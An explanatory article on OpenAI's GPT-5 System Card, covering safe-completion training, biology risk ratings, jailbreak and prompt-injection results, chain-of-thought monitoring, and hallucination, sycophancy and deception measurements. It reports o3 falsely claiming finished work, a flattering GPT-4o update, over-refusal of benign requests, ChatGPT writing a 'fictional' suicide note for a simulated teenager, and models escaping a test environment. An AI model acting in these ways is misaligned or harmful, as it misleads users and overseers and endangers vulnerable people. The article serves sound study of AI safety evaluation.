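# OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card: safe-completions, honesty claims and the precautionary biology rating

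## What the GPT-5 System Card is and what people dispute about it

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the safety tests it ran, the results, and the safeguards around the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August 2025 together with GPT-5, then its new flagship model for ChatGPT and outside developers. OpenAI writes its own cards, picks most of the tests, and decides what to publish, while outside groups supply a minority of the findings. Still, a card is usually the most detailed account available to outsiders of how a model behaved before release. OpenAI also uses the card to announce how dangerous it judges the model to be under its own policy on severe harm.

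OpenAI made three main claims in the GPT-5 System Card. It said it had moved from flat refusals to "safe-completions", a training method that rewards answers as helpful as the safety policy allows. It also said the new models made fewer factual errors, flattered users less and misreported their own work less often. Finally, it said it would treat the reasoning model as "High capability" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

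### The models behind the name

GPT-5 at launch was several models. In ChatGPT, a router picked one for each message. Most questions went to gpt-5-main, which is fast, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models manually. Users who reached their usage limit got a mini version of either model. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) chose a thinking model directly.

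Nearly every result in the card is a comparison with an older model, so the pairings matter:

| GPT-5 model | Role | Older model it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model for most ChatGPT questions | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller fast model, used past the limit | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasons at length before answering | OpenAI o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | OpenAI o4-mini |
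| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model, for developers | GPT-4.1-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation per answer | OpenAI o3 Pro |

Most of the card concerns gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI did not rerun its general safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". That seems fair for tests such as whether the model writes hateful text. The argument is weaker for dangerous skills, because extra computation can raise scores, and OpenAI conceded this by testing the pro setting separately on biology. The results for simulated network attacks cover gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not pro.

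### The Preparedness Framework and the verdicts

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The version in force at GPT-5's launch had three "tracked categories": biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research itself). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier; in biology, it could meaningfully help a novice create a severe biological threat. A Critical model could make new ways of causing severe harm possible. The framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

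OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a rating, and the company's leadership decides. For gpt-5-thinking, the group recommended High in biology and chemistry. It then read an internal Safeguards Report and found that the protections sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI published only a summary of that report because some of the detail could help attackers. That reason is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the most important step, OpenAI's decision that the safeguards on its own model are good enough.

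OpenAI placed the GPT-5 models below High in the other two categories. The cybersecurity evidence came partly from a "cyber range", an imitation network in which a model must complete an attack from start to finish. OpenAI ran each of five scenarios thirty times. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice without hints, and with hints it became the first model to break into a simulated online shop. OpenAI says the likely reason is that gpt-5-thinking tends to make shorter attempts. If so, its score of zero partly reflects the length of those attempts and is weaker evidence that it can't carry out such attacks. In separate challenges run by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would be of limited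 help to a moderately skilled attacker.

OpenAI reported modest gains across its self-improvement tests and no results close to alarming. The most telling test uses 20 real problems that had each delayed a team at OpenAI by more than a day. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, at 2%. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, estimated that the model has a "time horizon" of about 2 hours 15 minutes, meaning it completes half of the software tasks that take people that long. The 95% interval ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, and the estimate for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR judged it unlikely that gpt-5-thinking would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and survive outside human control.

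### How OpenAI produced the numbers

Language models do most of the grading. OpenAI gives prompts to the model under test, and a second model, the autograder, grades the answers. For safety, the usual score is not_unsafe, the share of answers in which the autograder finds no violation of OpenAI's policy. One test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into producing what it was trained to withhold. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and o3 scored 0.985, so the autograder found violations in about 5 answers per thousand from the new model and 15 from the old one. The fast models scored lower, at 0.934 for gpt-5-main and 0.937 for GPT-4o. The safety of "GPT-5" therefore depends a good deal on which model the router sends a question to.

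The not_unsafe score doesn't measure usefulness, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect 1.0. It also counts a mild breach the same as a serious one. The graders are often OpenAI's own models. For some of the accuracy tests, o3 checked facts, and o1-preview, an older reasoning model, graded long answers about biological threats after OpenAI had compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's. Any mistake that the grader and the graded model share would go unnoticed unless a person read the answer.

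Comparing a model with its predecessor reduces some of these problems, since a grader's quirks should affect both similarly. The comparison can show progress, but not whether a model is safe enough. The baseline can also change, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest versions of its older models, whose scores may differ from those published at their launch. Some tests had become too easy. Recent models score almost perfectly on the standard set of forbidden requests, and OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing that set in favour of longer, harder conversations modelled on real use.

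A well-trained model refuses to show dangerous skills, so OpenAI measures them using a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse. In longer biology tasks run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt, so its results could not show the model's biology skills. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of the same tasks. OpenAI describes all such results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or more time could bring out more ability. It also warns that its error bars may be too narrow on small test sets, because they account for variation between repeated attempts at the same problems but not fully for variation in which problems are in the set.

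### Testers from outside

OpenAI says more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on the work, or roughly 12 hours each. Versions of the same sentence quoted in the days after launch gave the total as more than 9,000 hours. Some testers tried to get help with planning violence, while others tried to break the biology safeguards or plant hostile instructions in web pages and emails. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, ran its own tests with more than 70 of its experts and close to a million automated conversations. It rated gpt-5-thinking on a par with o3 or better in most critical areas, but found that the model could respond better to some people in mental distress.

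METR had three weeks for its evaluation, and its comments on the limits of that work matter as much as its results. It relied on OpenAI's word for several things it could not check, such as the claim that no training had directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR also pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company well before its public release. METR received access only near the end of that period, and the system card came out later still, on launch day.

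### A document that changed after launch

OpenAI updated the August 2025 system card on 24 April 2026, adding a section on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The new tests, 13 evaluations in 24 environments, measure whether a language model acting as a monitor can detect from that reasoning that something is wrong. The score, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's success rate on bad cases by its success rate on harmless ones, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero.

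Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers, and on average gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3. OpenAI used gpt-5-thinking itself as the monitor, so the result depends partly on how well the model reads reasoning like its own. In a second test, both gpt-5-thinking and o3 were mostly unable to change their reasoning when a user told them to. This helps monitoring because a model with little control over its chain of thought should be less able to keep evidence of misbehavior out of it.

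Adding these results later is better than leaving them out, but they could not have informed the decision to release GPT-5. Anyone who cites the card now should say which version they mean.

### What became of the people behind it

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and built several of the tests in the card, including MLE-bench, in which models enter machine-learning competitions. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

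OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, and the dispute is over whether that arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, as Darth Sahara reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026).

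David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, then left the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches. The GPT-5 card dates from those years and is probably one of those reports. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account that quotes him at length, adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and was still advertising for a "safety transparency editor" as late as 10 September.

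Robinson gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for trouble and strengthening the safeguards afterwards. He argued that the time for trial and error is over, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work as carefully as people who run nuclear plants. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. The company replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

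Robinson was attacking the pace and habits of the whole company, and none of this shows that any figure in the GPT-5 card is wrong. But 华尔街见闻 reports that he also doubts existing safety tests can identify what a model really intends. That complaint applies directly to the card, because much of it reports results from such tests.

### Where readers disagree

The programmer Simon Willison, who had two weeks of early access to GPT-5 and liked it a lot, read the card on launch day. In *GPT-5* (Willison, 2025), he called it vague, "as usual", about training data. OpenAI names broad sources (the public internet, partners, users and paid trainers) and little else. He also called the section on prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material a model reads, "pretty weak sauce". In the chart he reproduced, attackers allowed up to ten tries beat gpt-5-thinking 56.8% of the time. This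 was the best result of any model shown, ahead of o3 at 62.7%, but the chart left out Anthropic's newest models. Willison concluded that the problem remains unsolved and that developers should not relax just because the number improved. He is right to be cautious, because by his reading of the chart a single attempt succeeded about 6% of the time, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed only about 46% of the time. The higher measured figure suggests that attackers gain more from persistence than they would if each attempt were independent.

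The larger disagreements concern the card's three main claims. People dispute whether safe-completions make answers safer, since a partial answer to a risky question might do harm that a refusal would have prevented. They also dispute whether the gains in honesty are real, because OpenAI's own models did much of the grading and outside testers found gpt-5-thinking reasoning about being tested. On biology, they dispute whether OpenAI had sound grounds for rating the model High without proof, and whether the safeguards held when skilled people tried to break them.

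## Safe-completions: the case for scoring answers instead of intent

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to answer a risky request in full if the user's intent seemed innocent and to decline if it seemed malicious. The weakness of this approach, called refusal training, is that the model has little evidence of intent except the user's wording, which someone who means harm can choose carefully.

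*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of judging intent with two versions of a question about fireworks. Both asked o3 for the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 worked out the figures and recommended parts. The other began "Tell me how", and o3 reasoned that the request was for weapon instructions and refused in one line. OpenAI's post for general readers, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that the user might be planning a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. A full answer would help all three, including the person building explosives, while a flat refusal would also leave the two harmless users without help.

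GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the first wording. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. This is still mostly a refusal, though a better one than o3's, and an honest fireworks technician would get less from GPT-5 than from o3. Yuan and colleagues show only GPT-5's answer to the first wording, so the example doesn't establish that GPT-5 treats the two wordings alike.

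### How the training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3, in which a model learns to reason about the written safety policy before it answers. To make examples for the first stage, the researchers give a reasoning model a risky prompt along with the policy for its category, tell it to consult the policy, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out examples with unsafe answers. The researchers remove the policy from the prompts and train the new model on what remains, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

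Under deliberative alignment the examples taught a choice between complying and refusing. The new examples teach three kinds of response:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless request in full.
- **Safe-completion:** the model gives general guidance, without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines a request that it can't safely meet even in part, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

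In one training example, a user asks about paying only for chewing gum while walking out with earbuds in a bag. The answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and recommends saving up for the earbuds.

The second stage is reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer helps indirectly, through a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

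r = h × s

Some illustrative numbers show how the formula behaves.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and unsafe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed and borderline | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

With these numbers, a bare refusal earns barely more reward than a dangerous answer. The much larger reward for a safe overview draws the model away from both. But the borderline answer earns slightly more than the overview, and any answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 would beat the overview if its safety score was above two thirds. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". A strict constraint would give zero to every answer with a safety score below 1, whereas multiplying the two scores lets extra helpfulness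 offset a small breach.

How much this matters depends on the safety grader. If only trivial slips score 0.7, the trade does little harm. A grader that misses the danger in a technical answer is a worse problem, because it will give that answer a full score and training will reinforce the mistake.

Both graders receive the prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought. The reward therefore doesn't directly train the model to make its reasoning look safe, which is useful for monitoring that reasoning later.

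### The new rule, and what remains of intent

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour along with the training. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. The new policy's test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and help with ideas can all count. For example, the model now answers a question about car thieves' most effective tactics with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

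Intent still matters in one case. If a user openly states a wish to do harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This is sensible, but it brings back part of the old problem, since a user can avoid the rule by not stating the plan. However, a user who hides the plan should now get only an overview, not the full instructions.

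### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same data, amount of safety training and o4-mini-like design, and were meant to differ only in the type of safety training. The models in the production pair, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, also differ in design, data and general ability.

The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered each prompt four times. An autograder marked every answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

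In the production pair, gpt-5-thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, which is the cleaner test, safety improved only on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues report this in a footnote and argue that the extra failures are probably mild. They also suggest that the method works better on stronger models, which would explain why gpt-5-thinking gained more. That may be right, but gpt-5-thinking could also be safer than o3 for reasons unrelated to safe-completions, and the two explanations can't be separated with these experiments.

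Helpfulness rose in both pairs, and in the controlled pair it rose by more than a full point on malicious prompts. That gain is less impressive than it sounds because of how the scale works. A bare refusal scores 1, an answer that adds safety advice scores 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives scores 3. Safe-completion training rewards those additions, so a model that has learned to explain its refusals will gain a point or two almost automatically. Some users will value the explanation, but others will find that they still can't get what they asked for.

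The results on severity are more persuasive. A separate autograder, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated how much harm each unsafe answer could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it rated 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These percentages exclude safe answers, so a model could lower its percentage by giving more low-harm unsafe answers. But gpt-5-thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so this doesn't explain its lower percentage. In the controlled pair, safety on the biology prompts was level and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

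### What people made of the answers

All of those scores came from language models. As a check, Yuan and colleagues hired people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts on illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and they judged safety by their own standards rather than OpenAI's policy.

| | Controlled: safe-completion | Controlled: refusal | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
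|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

In the controlled pair, reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating a third less often to the safe-completion model than to the other model. They gave it half as often to gpt-5-thinking as to o3. The reviewers' ratings are the best evidence for the method because they cover the controlled pair and don't depend on OpenAI's graders or rules. Their weakness is that OpenAI chose reviewers with a strong record in office-type knowledge work, who may not notice which details in a technical answer would help a criminal.

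The GPT-5 System Card describes a test in which OpenAI recruited 25 red teamers (testers who play the attacker) with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to seek help planning violent attacks. Each message went to gpt-5-thinking and o3 at the same time, with the models' names hidden, and the testers rated which answer was safer. They rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time and o3 34.9%. OpenAI attributes the result partly to safe-completion training and partly to how much detail the models gave.

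OpenAI calls this effect large, citing a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.61. But that figure compares 65.1% with its remainder, 34.9%. Comparing 65.1% with the 50% expected from two equally safe models gives about 0.31, which is usually considered small to medium. The testers did see a real difference, but they still judged o3 the safer model in more than a third of comparisons.

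### Weaker results for the fast model

gpt-5-main handles most ChatGPT questions, and the card's results for it are mixed. On OpenAI's harder test set, built from realistic conversations, it did significantly better than GPT-4o on both violent and non-violent illicit requests, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI attributes the improvements to safe-completions. It notes that o4-mini scores about as low on threatening hate speech, and says its researchers read the answers in the sexual content category and found the violations mild.

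GPT-4o and gpt-5-main differ in many ways, and nobody ran a controlled comparison between them, so the case for crediting safe-completions with the gains is no stronger than the case for blaming them for the losses. It is at least plausible that safe-completions explain the gains, because most ambiguous prompts occur among illicit requests, and the controlled pair improved there too.

Jailbreak tests showed a similar split. gpt-5-thinking beat o3 in all four categories. On violence prompts, for example, the autograder found about 1 violation per thousand answers from gpt-5-thinking and 8 from o3. It found 52 from gpt-5-main, the fast model, and 45 from GPT-4o. gpt-5-main also did slightly worse than GPT-4o on prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate, and did better only on sexual content.

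OpenAI promised to work on both categories that got worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August with an update released on 3 October. The score for sexually exploitative content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for threatening hate speech rose only from 0.780 to 0.791.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test

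In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns on online safety, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, researchers sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers and 52 of GPT-4o's to be harmful. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, and often placed a warning next to the risky material.

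According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), CCDH claimed that safe-completions prevent unsafe answers less well than refusals did, and it urged EU regulators to act. The test can't support such a specific claim because the two models differ in too many other ways. OpenAI's production comparison can't prove the opposite for the same reason. The main gap is also small. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, a difference of 11 in 120 could easily arise by chance. The gap in encouragement is far too large to arise that easily, though an offer to continue may lead to either a harmful answer or a safer one.

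OpenAI replied that the study missed improvements from early October, including an updated model, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls. It also said that the researchers had used the API, which has fewer safeguards than ChatGPT (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*). OpenAI's own figures support the first point. Its October addendum reports that the score on requests for self-harm instructions rose from 0.805 to 0.890, and that the score on a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI picked these prompts because earlier models handled them badly, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use. Still, a jump that large means the August model had a serious weakness.

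The point about the API doesn't apply to a smaller test the group ran on 16 September 2025, before the update. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. When asked for a goodbye note to the girl's parents, ChatGPT said it couldn't write a realistic suicide note and then wrote a "fictional, safe, and educational" one. It warned that an extreme diet was unsafe and then laid out a five-day version. CCDH redacted the answers, so readers can't judge how bad they were. In some exchanges the researchers said the material was for a presentation, which is the sort of innocent framing that safe-completions should withstand.

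These cases show a limit of the idea itself. Withholding detail makes an answer about explosives less dangerous because the danger is in the detail, but a suicide note contains no instructions to leave out, and calling it fictional changes little for a teenager in distress. Yuan and colleagues' main results cover illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information but have no category for self-harm, so CCDH tested the method in an area where the published evidence for it was thinnest.

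### What became of the approach

Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had reported a similar approach in February 2025, six months before the GPT-5 system card, when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within policy and more helpful. By 2026 other researchers were treating safe-completions as an established direction and looking for more efficient ways to get the same behaviour.

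In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) aim to make refusals more constructive without retraining the model. They alter its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. One adjustment pushes the model towards refusing. They derive it by comparing activations on harmful prompts the model refused with those on harmful prompts it answered. A second adjustment pushes the model towards explaining itself and suggesting a safe alternative. The method acts only when the activations already lean towards refusal. The push to refuse is strongest at the start of the answer and then fades, while the push towards alternatives grows. On two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this produced more constructive refusals without making the models less useful on harmless requests.

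Kwon and colleagues keep the refusal and add help after it, whereas OpenAI's method also allows a partial answer with no refusal. Kwon's team also measures "leakage", which is how often answers that offer an alternative turn out to be unsafe. This is worth measuring because CCDH complained about harmful material inside answers that ChatGPT had presented as safe.

OpenAI still judges its later models by their answers. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), it scores answers to jailbreaks by whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm", nearly the same phrase as in the 2025 policy. This doesn't show whether training still multiplies helpfulness by safety. Resistance to jailbreaks is now high in some areas. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons in one attempt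 at 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Self-harm has proved harder. In simulated conversations with a difficult user, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. In November 2026 CCDH published another test, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) attributes to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The researchers posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. The 2025 test did not simulate children in the same way, so the two sets of figures can't show whether ChatGPT has become safer since.

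## Hallucination, sycophancy and deception: the reported gains and how far to trust them

A model that withholds dangerous details can still mislead users on ordinary questions by stating falsehoods (hallucination), telling them what they want to hear (sycophancy), or misreporting its own reasoning and actions (which OpenAI calls deception). OpenAI reported large reductions in all three. Outside testers confirmed some of the improvement, but their results vary widely with the kind of test.

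### False claims

OpenAI's main test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors.

| | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with an error | 26% lower | 65% lower |
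| Share of answers with at least one major error | 44% lower | 78% lower |

People who independently checked the extracted claims agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. Random mistakes by the grader, even frequent ones, would shrink the gap between two models rather than create one. Suppose 10% of one model's claims and 5% of another's are false, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the true claims. It would report error rates of 19% and 14.5%, so a halving would look like a fall of about a quarter. Mistakes that favour the newer model are a more serious worry. For example, if gpt-5-thinking's errors are subtler than o3's, a grader searching the web may miss more of them.

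OpenAI also used prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. o3 graded the answers by listing the claims in each one and checking them online in batches of ten. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. o3 should be more likely to miss the kinds of error it makes itself, so using it as the grader probably didn't inflate gpt-5-thinking's improvement. In difficult health conversations, using examples that at least two physicians had validated, OpenAI found that hallucinations fell eightfold from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

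The improvement is much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, when the models have no web access. The last column below shows the share of questions the model declined to answer, which is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
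| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |

gpt-5-thinking knew barely more than o3 and declined a few more questions. When it didn't get the right answer, it still guessed about nine times in ten (40 out of 45). The mini model guessed only a third of the time (26 out of 78), which is a far bigger change in behaviour. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an outside evaluation of reasoning models, noticed a similar pattern, with encouraging signs from GPT-5-mini and less encouraging ones from the stronger GPT-5 models.

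*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives a likely reason for the guessing. Most tests reward right answers and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better, and developers want good scores. On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%, even though o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and his co-authors want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, which they think would help more than adding hallucination tests.

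Models make far more errors on harder questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, asked follow-up questions in each conversation, and told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge then read the cited sources, in full where necessary. Without web search, the hallucination rate was 64.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 53.8% for the later GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate was 38.2%.

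These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, and some of those claims will be true. They also chose difficult material. On LongFact, whose topics are well documented online, they put the GPT-5 family's error rate at around 1% even without browsing. The fivefold improvement over o3 is therefore real, but it was measured on fairly easy questions and is weak evidence of how often a lawyer will find an invented precedent.

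Later training can also undo a gain. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, mainly to improve its answers to people in distress, and reported that the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%, the same as GPT-4o's. The test has four thousand questions, so a three-point rise is probably more than noise.

### Flattery, and a score that became a reward

OpenAI had a recent sycophancy problem to fix. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the behaviour to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this reward, combined with other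 changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and the company released the update.

OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, presumably not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, which makes the fall more impressive.

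Training a model on a score makes the score a less reliable measure. A grader may detect gushing praise but miss quieter kinds of agreement, so the model can improve its score by dropping the praise and agreeing as before. For example, it might give someone with a bad business plan two minor criticisms and then help enthusiastically with carrying it out. That answer would look balanced to a grader, but the advice would be no better.

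OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for training and for its published scores. The results from real users suggest that the model hadn't merely learned to handle the test prompts. But a person or a model still had to label those answers, and a grader with the same weaknesses as the training grader would miss the same flattery. A more independent test would use questions with known answers and count how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

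### People in distress

Agreeing with someone who is delusional or suicidal can do particular harm. Microsoft called gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in two of the three groups of harms it tested, but not in psychosocial harms, which include emotional dependence and bad advice in a crisis. The weakness Microsoft found in answers to people in distress matched what OpenAI had seen in its earlier models.

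The October 2025 update was OpenAI's main response. More than 170 mental health experts helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards became 65–80% less common. The model's score on a new test of how it handles unhealthy emotional attachment rose from 0.507 to 0.976.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to serious cases and found 39–52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The 65–80% estimate instead compares the updated model with the August version of GPT-5, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But unless the August version was worse than GPT-4o, the clinicians' gain over it would have been no larger than 39–52%.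 The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the quality of these answers.

### Training a model to admit failure

o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken or finished work it hadn't finished. Reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour, because a grader that mistakes a convincing claim for a finished task will reward the claim.

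OpenAI's remedy was to give gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and reward it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some coding tasks required hardware or network access that the model didn't have. In other exercises, researchers disabled the model's web browser or removed the image that a question was about. OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on four tests:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
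|---|---|---|
| Coding with an obstacle: deceptive answers | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive answers | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive answers | 9% | 87% |
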